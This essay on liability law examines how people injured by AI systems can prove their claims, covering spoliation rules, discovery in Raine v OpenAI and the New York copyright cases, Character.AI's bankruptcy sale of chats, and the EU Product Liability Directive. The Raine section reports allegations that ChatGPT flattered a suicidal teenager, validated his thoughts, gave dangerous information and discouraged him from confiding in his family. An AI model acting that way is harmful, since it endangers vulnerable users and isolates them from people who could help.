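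Canadian judges trace their law of spoliation, the destruction of relevant evidence, to the Supreme Court's decision in *St Louis v The Queen* (1896). A contractor who claimed payment from the government for labour on a Montreal bridge had destroyed his own records of the work. The court accepted that destroying evidence raises a presumption against the person who did it. But other evidence can rebut the presumption, and the contractor won his appeal.

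In *McDougall v Black & Decker* (2008), a claim about a house fire, Alberta's Court of Appeal restated the rule on spoliation, which means intentionally destroying relevant evidence when a lawsuit has begun or is expected. The court presumes that the evidence would not have helped the party who destroyed it. That party can rebut the presumption by showing that it did not intend to affect the lawsuit, or by proving its case by other means. If the loss was unintentional, a judge may still exclude an expert's report or refuse to award costs, but normally the trial judge should decide what to do after hearing all the evidence.

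Tesla would probably not have faced this presumption in Canada either, because Bloom was not persuaded that it had deliberately tried to destroy anything.

### Misconduct and imbalance

Spoliation rules address misconduct, whereas the exclusive-knowledge principle in *Hanrahan* addresses an imbalance in knowledge that may be nobody's fault. Suppose the developer of the warehouse crane deletes its logs every 30 days, and the injured worker first complains after three months. If the developer had no reason to expect a claim, it did nothing wrong by deleting the logs, and neither the American nor the Canadian rule would help the worker. An Irish court could still make the developer prove that it took care, if the developer alone was able to prove it.

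An adverse inference also covers less than a shift in the legal burden. If the developer had deleted the log after receiving the complaint, a court might presume that the log showed the software releasing the pallet, but that would not prove that the developer had tested the software carelessly. If the legal burden shifted, the developer would have to prove that it had taken care throughout, including in matters that no log records.

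A claimant seeking a sanction for spoliation must also show that the evidence existed. The claimants in *Benavides* could do this only because the police had kept the car's computers and a hacker could read them. The claimants had been preparing for trial without the snapshot, and if they had never found it, they could not have shown that Tesla had it. A hosted AI system leaves no computer at the scene for the police to keep.

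The exclusive-knowledge principle may well not have helped the plaintiffs in that situation. Tesla believed it had no snapshot, so it could have argued, like the insurers' bureau in *Rothwell*, that it knew no more about the crash than they did. Their strict liability claims did not require proof of carelessness, so they would have needed the court to shift the burden of proof on the defect or on causation. Under Henchy's reasoning about discovery, the burden would have stayed with them once they had the data.

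### Whether it pays to keep records

A developer that keeps good records may be preserving evidence that will be used to hold it liable. Suppose 100 injured people bring similar claims, and full records would prove the developer careless in 40 cases and clear it in the other 60. Suppose also that without the records, the claimants would win only ten cases if they had the burden of proof, and the developer would win only 20 if it had the burden.

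| Rule | Claims lost if the developer keeps its records | Claims lost if it routinely deletes them before any claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant has the burden, with no rule on missing records | 40 | 10 |
| Claimant has the burden, with an adverse inference for deliberate destruction | 40 | 10 |
| Developer has the burden | 40 | 80 |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate a weakness in the American and Canadian rules on spoliation. These rules give a developer a reason to keep records once it expects a claim, but they also encourage it to delete them on a short schedule before then. The old American approach, which allowed an adverse inference for negligence, would not fix this, because a developer with no reason to expect a lawsuit has no duty to keep evidence for one. A reversed burden gives the developer a reason to keep the records, since it will need them to win.

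Even after a claim arrives, the threat of losing the case may not deter a dishonest developer. If it knows that a record proves its fault, it will lose by handing that record over, so deleting the record can hardly make things worse unless the court can impose an additional penalty, such as a fine or punitive damages. An honest but careless company facing a claim for hundreds of millions of dollars has little reason to organise its data better if the only consequence of a poor search is paying the other side's expenses. The *Benavides* verdict may have given companies a stronger reason, but the Eleventh Circuit could decide that the jury should never have heard about the search.

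Spoliation rules also do not cover records that a company never made. A developer that skips a safety test has destroyed no evidence. But if it must prove that it took care, the missing test weakens its defence. Shifting the burden can therefore encourage testing as well as record keeping.

Henchy's emphasis on discovery complicates this, because a developer with almost no documents could say that it had disclosed everything, just as Merck had. To avoid rewarding developers for having few documents, a court would have to ask whether a careful developer would have had more to disclose.

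Keeping every record would have drawbacks, especially for users who do not want a company to store their conversations. A developer that deletes chats to protect privacy should not automatically have to disprove negligence. But privacy is a poor excuse for discarding test results, version histories and records of release decisions, which usually contain little personal information. A court could reasonably expect a developer to keep those for years but let it delete chats much sooner, as long as it preserved the relevant ones after learning of a serious injury.

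Companies can also keep their records but make them harder for others to read. Greentheonly says that Tesla has tightened access to its crash data since 2019, and that he could not recover the snapshot from a similar crash today. Tesla may have good security reasons for this, but future claimants will depend more on the company's own searches. Neither spoliation rule would treat the tighter access as misconduct, but it would strengthen a claimant's argument under the exclusive-knowledge principle that only Tesla could prove what the car had done.

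## Raine v OpenAI: what a family can obtain from a chatbot's developer

When Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their teenage son's death, they already had his conversations with ChatGPT but not OpenAI's internal records of how it had designed and tested the chatbot. They may get those records through discovery, the procedure by which a court makes one party hand documents and data to the other. If they do, they may have less need for a rule that shifts the burden of proof.

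### The claim and the defence

Adam Raine, aged 16, lived with his family in Orange County, California. Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which represents his parents, describes him as a keen reader and basketball player who was considering a medical career. He began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025.

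Adam Raine's parents learned what he had discussed with ChatGPT by searching his devices. In the *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their lawyers at Edelson PC, they allege that its replies validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him dangerous information and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They blame the design of GPT-4o, the model he was using, including its flattery, its memory for personal details and its tendency to continue conversations about self-harm.

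The Raines are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence and strict product liability. Under both claims, they allege that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn users. They are also suing under California's unfair competition law, and seek damages for their own loss and for what Adam suffered before he died.

In its answer of November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that the chatbot had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk for years before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use. Both sides rely on Adam's conversations with ChatGPT, and the complaint itself quotes a message in which he traced his suicidal thoughts back to about age 11.

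The case has moved slowly. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped it with 11 similar cases so that one judge could manage them. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The order paused every case until a judge was assigned, and in the meantime nobody could ask the court to settle a discovery dispute.

In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed a team of lawyers to lead the claimants' side and warned them against delay and duplicated expense, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group of lawsuits had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No trial date had been reported.

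### What each side held

The family's copy of the conversations is good evidence of what ChatGPT told Adam, but they had it partly by luck. If he had deleted his chats, OpenAI would normally have erased its own copy by the time his parents sued, more than four months after he died.

The Raines could also use documents that OpenAI had published. Its 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that encouraged self-harm. In May 2024, days before GPT-4o's release, new guidelines required it to give users who raised the subject a space to feel heard, and not to end the conversation. The Raines say that OpenAI made this change to keep people using the product. The guidelines can't prove that, because they contain the new rule but not the reasons for it. Emails and minutes from the people who wrote the rule might prove it. OpenAI could answer that refusing to talk to a distressed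 person can also do harm, and the same records should show whether anyone at the company thought so at the time.

The evidence about testing is similar. OpenAI published test results for GPT-4o in its report on GPT-5, a later model. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly every time in single-message tests, but its score fell to 73.5 per cent in conversations with several turns. OpenAI described the second test as more challenging, so the length of the conversations may not explain the whole drop. But on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

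These results appeared in August 2025, after Adam's death. To prove carelessness, the family needs to know what OpenAI had tested before it released GPT-4o in May 2024. Citing press reports, they allege that the company cut months of planned safety testing to a week to launch a day before Google presented a rival model. OpenAI's test plans and results would confirm or refute this.

The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90 per cent confidence, and that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Their complaint refers to scores from OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside programmers can also use, so their lawyers may have run the family's copy of the messages through it. If so, the figures are evidence of what OpenAI could have detected, and only the company's own logs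 would show what it detected at the time and whether any person or program acted on it.

| Evidence | Who held it when the case began | What it could help to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's conversations | His family and probably OpenAI | What ChatGPT told him, and part of causation |
| Published guidelines and test results | Anyone | What OpenAI intended, and what it admits about the model's weaknesses |
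| Internal discussion of the guidelines | OpenAI | Breach: why it dropped the old rule and what alternatives it considered |
| Tests before release | OpenAI | Breach: what it knew, or failed to check |
| Flags on the account | OpenAI | Breach: whether it had warning and could have intervened |
| Medical and school records, memories of friends and relatives | His family, doctors and school | Causation: what else was affecting him |

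A complete set of flags would not settle whether OpenAI was careless, because the company would have to respond in the same way to other users with similar flags. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending five minutes on each of a million cases a week would take about 2,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI could argue that such review was impractical and intrusive. The Raines would reply that ending a conversation automatically requires no reviewers, and that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text. To decide between them, a court would want to know how often the system raised false alarms, and only OpenAI can count those across all its users.

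### Twenty million conversations

A group of copyright lawsuits in New York is the best guide to what a court will make OpenAI hand over. In these cases, newspapers and authors want to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their work.

In May 2025, in a dispute about newspaper articles, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case. Its duty to save new logs ended that September, after more than four months. The saved logs might help someone whom ChatGPT injured during those months, but only if another court gave them access.

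The newspapers asked for a sample of 120 million logs in July 2025 and accepted OpenAI's counteroffer of 20 million. According to The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, this was 0.5 per cent of the conversations OpenAI had preserved, which implies there were about 4 billion. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work.

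Wang refused on 7 November and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She refused to reconsider in December (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026 (National Law Review, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026). Resolving this one request took about six months, in litigation that The New York Times had begun in December 2023.

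To protect users, OpenAI had to remove identifying details from the logs, and a protective order restricted what the newspapers' lawyers could do with the logs. Wang thought OpenAI had not explained why users' privacy would still be at risk. Courts can protect trade secrets in much the same way. In a related case in San Francisco, authors and OpenAI agreed in 2024 that the authors' side would inspect the training data in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection.

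In a case like *Raine*, the family may want to see how ChatGPT answered other teenagers in distress, because a pattern of failures would suggest a fault in the design. Removing names may not protect those teenagers' privacy, since a long account of someone's family, school and illness can still identify them. A court could let a neutral expert read the conversations and report only how often the safeguards failed. That would protect the teenagers better, but the family would have to rely on the expert's judgment of what counted as a failure.

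The orders show that a developer cannot avoid discovery just by citing the size of its records or other people's privacy. They also show the value of not letting the company choose which conversations to produce. If OpenAI had chosen, the newspapers could not have checked what it left out. In *Benavides*, the claimants had to rely on Tesla to search its own servers for the crash data, and Tesla missed it.

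### Whether a claimant with discovery needs more

In *Hanrahan*, Henchy thought that full discovery from Merck had removed much of the unfairness of leaving the burden of proof on the family. His reasoning would apply even more strongly in California, where lawyers can also question a company's employees under oath before trial. If the Raines obtain the test results, the internal discussions and the flags, and can question the people responsible, they will no longer be ignorant of what OpenAI did.

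California nevertheless gives claimants both discovery and a reversed legal burden on one issue. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the case of a man injured while operating a loader on a building site, the state's Supreme Court held that a product's design can be defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Once the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The court reasoned that the evidence on alternative designs and their cost involves technical matters "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer", which is almost the same reason Henchy gave for his exception.

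The court said that this shifts the burden of persuasion as well as the burden of producing evidence, even though manufacturers in California already had to give discovery. There is a good case for requiring discovery and also shifting the burden. The Raines might learn from a document that OpenAI rejected a stricter rule on self-harm, but if the burden stayed with them, they would still have to show that the rule would have worked without making ChatGPT much less useful, whereas OpenAI can build a version with that rule and test it.

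The Raines rely on the *Barker* test and on a second test, which asks what an ordinary consumer would expect. But *Barker* shifts the burden of proof only for strict liability, so they must still prove negligence. Suppose that after full discovery the jury finds the evidence on the old refusal rule evenly balanced, because the rule might have saved some users but driven others away from help. The Raines would then win on the risks and benefits of the design, but lose the claim that OpenAI was negligent in dropping the rule. They would also have to persuade the court that ChatGPT is a product, which OpenAI can dispute by calling it a service.

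*Barker* does not relieve Adam's parents of proving causation, and OpenAI's files can supply only part of the evidence. The company could replay Adam's conversations through a version of GPT-4o that followed the old rule and see where it refused to continue. But no record at OpenAI can show what he would have done after a refusal. The evidence on that comes mostly from the people around him, and OpenAI is entitled to ask for it. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the company's lawyers had requested a list of everyone who attended his memorial. His parents' lawyers called this harassment. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in finding witnesses, but requests like this may deter other grieving families from suing.

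### What discovery cannot supply

A claimant who obtains records through discovery still has to analyze them. The lawyers who asked for the ChatGPT cases to be grouped together expected terabytes of data. Reading the 20 million logs in the New York case at one minute each would take one person about 167 working years, so the newspapers must rely on software and on experts who can design the search. Training data is also hard to search. By November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data in under three weeks. They then had to redo part of the work because the company's engineers had mistakenly erased some of their results.

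A newspaper group can afford this more easily than a family can. The Raines' lawyers may work for a share of any damages, but they still have to pay experts while the case lasts. Grouping the cases lets 33 claimants share one set of documents and one team of experts. This helps the families who sued later more than the Raines, who were among the first and had to wait for the rest. A person with an unusual injury from a less popular AI system would have nobody to share the cost with.

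Governments can pay for some of the investigation. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, in coordinated but separate lawsuits. Documents that come out in those cases could help private claimants, as the American safety regulator's investigation of General Motors helped Maria Johansson. The Raines have already used evidence from another case. Their complaint cites the transcript of a June 2025 hearing in the New York copyright litigation to show that OpenAI can train its models to refuse dangerous requests.

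A family may be unable to obtain some existing records because they contain confidential legal advice. The newspapers and authors in New York want to know why OpenAI deleted two sets of books it had used for training. Wang held that the company had given up its right to keep its lawyers' communications about the deletion secret. OpenAI's objection was still pending before Stein in January 2026, according to *Judge Stein upholds disovery of 20M ChatGPT chat logs of users* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. The blog considered this an even bigger issue than the logs. A developer that discusses its safety tests mainly through lawyers could try to keep those discussions secret too, although the test results themselves would be harder to withhold.

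Discovery also cannot produce the results of a test that nobody ran. If OpenAI never tested GPT-4o in long conversations before releasing it, the Raines would need an expert's help to build a case on that omission. If the burden were reversed, OpenAI would have to explain why it hadn't run the test.

Discovery removes much of the case for shifting the burden of proof when the developer has good records and the claimant has the money and expertise to use them. The case remains strongest against a developer that did little testing and kept few records.

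### Character.AI's chats at auction

Discovery also depends on the defendant still existing and still having its records when the claimant asks for them. Character.AI, an online service where people talk to chatbots that play characters, stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son in Florida. Her lawyers call it the first wrongful death case of its kind against an AI company in the United States, and by November 2025 they represented five more families. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case continue, treating the app as a product for her claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case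 and several others in January 2026, so no jury has weighed Character.AI's internal records in those cases.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Two days later a coalition of states told the court that any sale would have to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). The states had not yet objected to a particular sale.

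In November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject an auction that would include Character.AI chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). The company had told users that it did not sell personal information. Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026) reports that the only bidder it had disclosed was created a day before the company chose it.

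The attorneys general were trying to protect users' privacy, but much of the data they listed is also evidence. The data links each chat to a user's profile and includes the risk scores Character.AI gave to users it flagged. Those scores could show that the company had warning of a particular child's distress, which is what the Raines hope to learn from OpenAI's flags.

In early December a buyer won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, which still needed the court's approval. Character.AI announced that user data would move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. This is a sensible protection for most children, but the excluded data may be the most important evidence for a family with a claim over a child's injury. A bankrupt company that has sold its business has little reason to pay to store that data, and if it deletes the data to protect children's privacy,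 it will also destroy the proof of what its chatbots told them.

In claims over adults, the chats will belong to a buyer that had nothing to do with the harm. The claimant can demand them with a subpoena, a court order addressed to someone who is not a party to the case, but the buyer may not know how the old systems worked, and the engineers who do may have left. If the claimant asked an Irish court to shift the burden of proof, the bankrupt company could rely on *Rothwell* and argue that it no longer has any special ability to prove the facts. A court should be slow to accept this argument from a company that sold the records itself.

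The bankruptcy court could prevent most of these problems by making preservation a condition of the sale. A neutral custodian could keep a sealed copy of the chats, risk scores and safety records, and release only the parts a judge approves for a particular claim. This would preserve the children's conversations for families without the buyer needing to hold them.

A bankruptcy filing also halts most lawsuits against the company, but usually not lawsuits against other defendants, such as Google, or government enforcement actions. Families with unresolved claims against Character.AI may have to seek a share of what remains alongside its other creditors. The winning bid is about a quarter of the compensatory damages the jury set in *Benavides*, so even a claimant who could make the company disprove negligence might recover very little.

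## The European Union's rules: disclosure first, then a presumption

The European Union has tried to legislate on a problem that Irish and Canadian judges have handled case by case. On 28 September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed two directives on compensation for harm. A directive is a law that each of the 27 member states must write into its national law, a step called transposition. The AI Liability Directive would have helped people who sue over carelessness, but the Commission has withdrawn it. The revised Product Liability Directive became law in 2024 and does not require claimants to prove carelessness. Both would make a developer hand over evidence, and both use presumptions to help a claimant who still cannot prove her case.

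### The proposal for claims based on fault

The AI Liability Directive would have changed only how claimants prove negligence, leaving each country's definition of it in place. Article 3 of the proposal covered evidence about high-risk AI systems, the category that the EU's AI Act regulates most heavily, which includes many AI medical devices and recruitment tools. A claimant with a plausible case could ask a court to order the developer or deployer to disclose evidence about a particular system. Someone who had not yet sued could also apply if the company had already refused her request. The court could order only necessary and proportionate disclosure and had to consider trade secrets.

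If a defendant disobeyed the disclosure order, the court would presume the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. A developer that withheld its test results might therefore have had to prove that it had tested with due care.

Article 4 dealt with causation. For Nora Walsh, whose brain scan an AI tool wrongly labelled routine, it would have created a rebuttable presumption that the developer's carelessness caused the wrong label, but not that the label caused her brain damage. The presumption applied only if three conditions held:

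1. The defendant had breached a duty of care meant to prevent this kind of damage, and the claimant had proved the breach or the court had presumed it.
2. It was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the system's output.
3. The claimant had proved that the output caused the damage.

A claimant suing the developer of a high-risk system could invoke the presumption only for breaches of certain AI Act duties, such as those on training data and human oversight. The developer could avoid the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. For other AI systems, the presumption applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove.

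It made sense to limit the presumption to the link between a developer's carelessness and the AI system's output, because that is the part of causation the developer has special knowledge of.

### Why the Commission withdrew it

Technology companies and their trade associations argued that the proposal was premature because most of the AI Act did not yet apply, and unnecessary because the revised Product Liability Directive would already cover many injuries. Some governments had similar doubts. In January 2025 Kosma Złotowski, who was drafting the opinion of the European Parliament's internal market committee, also called the proposal premature and unnecessary.

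On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal, saying it foresaw no agreement. The Commission formally withdrew it later that year. Axel Voss, the German conservative leading Parliament's work on the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing legal uncertainty that would benefit only the largest technology companies.

The two directives overlapped, as critics said, when a defective product physically injured somebody, but they overlapped much less on other claims. The surviving directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, gives companies no right to compensation, and seldom applies to a deployer that merely uses somebody else's system badly. Claimants in these cases must rely on national law, which in Ireland includes the exclusive-knowledge principle from *Hanrahan*.

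### What the surviving directive covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability directive from 1985. As before, the claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

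Software now counts as a product, even if people use it only over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. This largely settles for the EU a question still open in *Raine*, where OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is a service. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

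Only individuals have a right to compensation, though someone who takes over their claim, such as an insurer, can also sue. The directive covers death, personal injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and loss of data, except data used even partly for work. Discrimination and invasions of privacy are not enough by themselves for a claim under the directive, so the accountant whom an AI hiring tool rejected would not have one.

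An injured person has three years to sue, starting from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

The directive applies to products first supplied in the EU after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to govern products first supplied before that date. Read literally, neither rule covers a product first supplied on 9 December itself.

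A bigger difficulty is dating a system that keeps changing. A company may have launched a chatbot in 2024 and replaced the underlying model several times since. An update counts as a new product if it is a "substantial modification". Where product safety rules do not define that term, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and must also change the hazard or increase the risk. A developer that predicted regular upgrades in its risk assessment could argue that no later version qualifies. The claimant could reply that a newly trained model is a separate product, even if the chatbot keeps its old name.

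### A weekly medicine taken every day

Suppose a developer launches an AI home-care assistant in Ireland in March 2027, after the country has transposed the directive. A care agency supplies the assistant to Eileen Foley, aged 74, who takes methotrexate once a week for arthritis. The assistant tells her to take it every day. Nine days later she is in hospital because her bone marrow has stopped making enough blood cells, a known effect of too much methotrexate. Foley still has the messages on her tablet. The developer has evaluation records that would show how the assistant handles weekly medicines, but it refuses to let her see them.

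The developer might first argue that she is complaining about information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that recommended putting grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

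Foley would answer that her complaint is about the software that worked out the schedule. She has the better argument, because the assistant's purpose is to schedule medicines safely. A general chatbot that accurately quoted a wrong dose from a website would be harder to classify.

Under Article 9, Foley must present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Her messages, prescription and hospital records should be enough. The court must then order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. She could reasonably ask for the tests on medicine schedules, other users' reports of wrong doses and the history of the version she used. A demand for all the training data would probably fail.

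The developer will say that its evaluations are trade secrets. The court must take this into account, but it can order disclosure and still protect the secrets, for example by limiting who sees the documents, closing part of a hearing or releasing an edited transcript.

The court can also require the developer to present evidence in an easily understood form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. According to the recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of the directive, disclosure can include new documents that the defendant compiles from what it already has. A judge might therefore order a table of dosing errors for each version of the assistant. This would help claimants who, like the Raines, may receive more records than they can afford to analyse.

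Article 9 also lets the developer ask for Foley's medical records if it shows that it needs them for its defence.

These rules will make less difference in Ireland, which already has discovery, than in countries such as Germany, where courts have traditionally ordered much less of it. The rules apply only to the parties, so Foley would have to use national law to get records from the care agency unless she sued it too. Like discovery, they don't help if the records don't exist.

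### The presumptions in Article 10

Article 10 leaves the burden of proving defect, damage and causation with the claimant, but gives her five ways to make the court presume a defect, causation or both.

| What Foley shows | What the court must presume |
|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires | Defect |
| The assistant broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
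| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | Defect |
| The assistant was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

The developer's refusal to produce its evaluations gives Foley the first presumption, and she does not have to show that it acted in bad faith. In *Benavides*, by contrast, the judge refused to treat Tesla's car as defective because she was not persuaded that the company had deliberately withheld the crash data. Under Article 10, an honest failure to find a file on the company's own servers might be enough for the presumption. The directive does not explain what happens if the file turns up before the trial, as it did in *Benavides*.

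The presumption gives honest developers a good reason to search properly. Like the rules on spoliation, it is less of a threat to a developer whose records would prove the claimant's case anyway. Any further punishment for withholding evidence depends on national law.

Foley could also argue that the assistant obviously malfunctioned. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. This resembles res ipsa loquitur, but the court presumes a defect in the product rather than carelessness by its maker. If the assistant had the correct prescription and still changed "weekly" to "daily", the malfunction seems obvious. It would be much less obvious if the assistant had made a small error in adjusting a patient's dose for her kidney disease.

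Foley can use the fourth presumption to show causation because bone marrow failure is typical of a methotrexate overdose. The developer might object that this rule requires a court to have "established" the defect, not just presumed it. The text does not settle the point. Foley's reading, that a presumed defect is enough, seems better because an unrebutted presumption is supposed to be treated as proof. If she is wrong, the developer's refusal to disclose would help her much less.

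### How likely is "likely"?

The last presumption matters most when a developer cooperates. Suppose the developer had handed over all its records, and they contained good results on weekly medicines but no explanation for the mistake. Foley could then argue that proving a defect was excessively difficult.

The claimant would have to give reasons why she faces excessive difficulty, but would not have to prove it. Recital 48 lists machine learning among the things that can make a case too complex, along with any causal link that would require her to explain the inner workings of an AI system. It adds that she need not explain the system's particular characteristics to show excessive difficulty.

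Foley must also show that a defect is "likely", and the directive does not define the word. If it means more likely than not, this presumption barely helps her in Ireland, because a claimant who shows that has already met the ordinary standard of proof. It would still help in countries where judges must be close to certain. Legislators seem to have been thinking of those countries, since they objected in the recital that national standards often require "a high degree of probability".

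If "likely" means something less, such as a serious possibility, the rule would help claimants everywhere. A judge who saw a 40 per cent chance of a defect would have to presume the defect unless the developer rebutted the presumption. The EU's Court of Justice will probably have to choose between these readings, because the directive should mean the same thing in every member state.

### What the developer can answer

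The developer may rebut any of these presumptions, but the directive does not specify how strong the developer's evidence must be. If the developer must prove that the assistant was probably safe, the presumption works like a reversed legal burden on that element, and Foley wins when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the developer need only raise a serious doubt, she loses on the same evidence. The developer would point out that recital 48 describes the rule on excessive difficulty as a way of "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". Foley would reply that leaving the judge undecided is not enough to rebut a presumption.

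To rebut the presumption of defect, the developer has to show that the assistant was as safe as people were entitled to expect. It would probably need the evaluation records that it refused to disclose. Evidence of careful work, which was enough for the hospital in *Lindsay*, is not enough by itself here, because a product can be defective even if its manufacturer was careful.

The problem of error rates arises again here. Suppose the records show that the assistant gave a daily schedule for 12 of every 1,000 weekly medicines. The developer might argue that no such tool is perfect and that its instructions told users to check with a pharmacist. Foley would probably still win on those figures, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and people are entitled to expect a high level of safety from a product that tells elderly patients what to take.

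The developer could also dispute causation, for example by proving that the pharmacy supplied tablets of the wrong strength, or that a care worker filled Foley's pill box without looking at the assistant's instructions.

If those arguments fail, Article 11 provides several defences, which the developer has to prove. A manufacturer is normally not liable if the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. This defence does not cover defects in software that the manufacturer still controls, including updates, so the developer could not blame a faulty update it had released in May. Another defence applies if a legal requirement caused the defect, but no law would have required a daily dose.

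The developer's last option would be the development risk defence, which requires it to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. Showing that its own staff were unaware of the defect would not be enough. Doctors and pharmacists have long known that patients confuse weekly and daily methotrexate, and a simple test might have exposed the mistake. The defence would be stronger if the failure appeared only after an unusual combination of inputs that no known testing method would have found. Member states may exclude the defence for certain products if the public interest justifies it, and those that already exclude it may continue to do so.

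If the agency was also to blame, perhaps because a nurse saw the schedule and did nothing, Foley can still recover full compensation from the developer. The developer may then claim a share from the agency under national law. The court may reduce Foley's compensation only for her own fault, for example if she ignored a clear warning from her pharmacist.

### The AI Act's duties to keep records

Article 9 is more useful if the law also makes developers keep evidence. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does this for high-risk systems. Its Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require developers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

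The six-month minimum is much longer than the 30 days OpenAI keeps its API monitoring logs by default, but much shorter than the three years Foley has to sue. A developer could comply with it and still have deleted the log by the time it heard of her claim.

Article 18 of the Act requires the developer to keep a system's technical documentation for longer than the log, until ten years after the system is put on the market. The documentation includes a description of the training data and dated, signed test reports. These may be more useful to a claimant than the log, especially if she already has the messages. The Act requires the developer to show them to regulators and not to her, but a court could order the developer to disclose them under Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive.

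Article 10 also connects the two laws. Under the recitals, a product is presumed defective if, for example, it lacks a logging function that the law requires. A developer could object that a log does not prevent an overdose, and that Article 10 covers only safety rules meant to protect against the damage in question. The recital is a good answer, although recitals are not binding as articles are. It is less clear that the presumption would apply if the developer built in logging but deleted the logs too soon, because the product would have had the required function.

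These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in 2026 the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, backed new dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Foley's assistant would probably be a medical device, so on this timetable its developer would have no logging duty under the Act when she fell ill in 2027. Rules on medical devices might still require the developer to keep other records.

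Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have had a separate duty since August 2025 to maintain technical documentation on how they trained and tested each model, including evaluation results. They have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty began. A developer based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there, who keeps the documentation for ten years. This duty preserves evidence about the model's design, but it does not require anyone to keep users' conversations.

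### Ireland and the other member states

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the Product Liability Directive. Many still had a great deal to do six months before the deadline, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026).

| Position in June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Finished | Hungary |
| Had published a draft or proposal | Croatia, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Netherlands, Slovakia, Sweden |
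| Preparing or drafting | Austria, Ireland, Italy, Portugal, Romania |
| No significant progress | Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia, France, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Slovenia, Spain |

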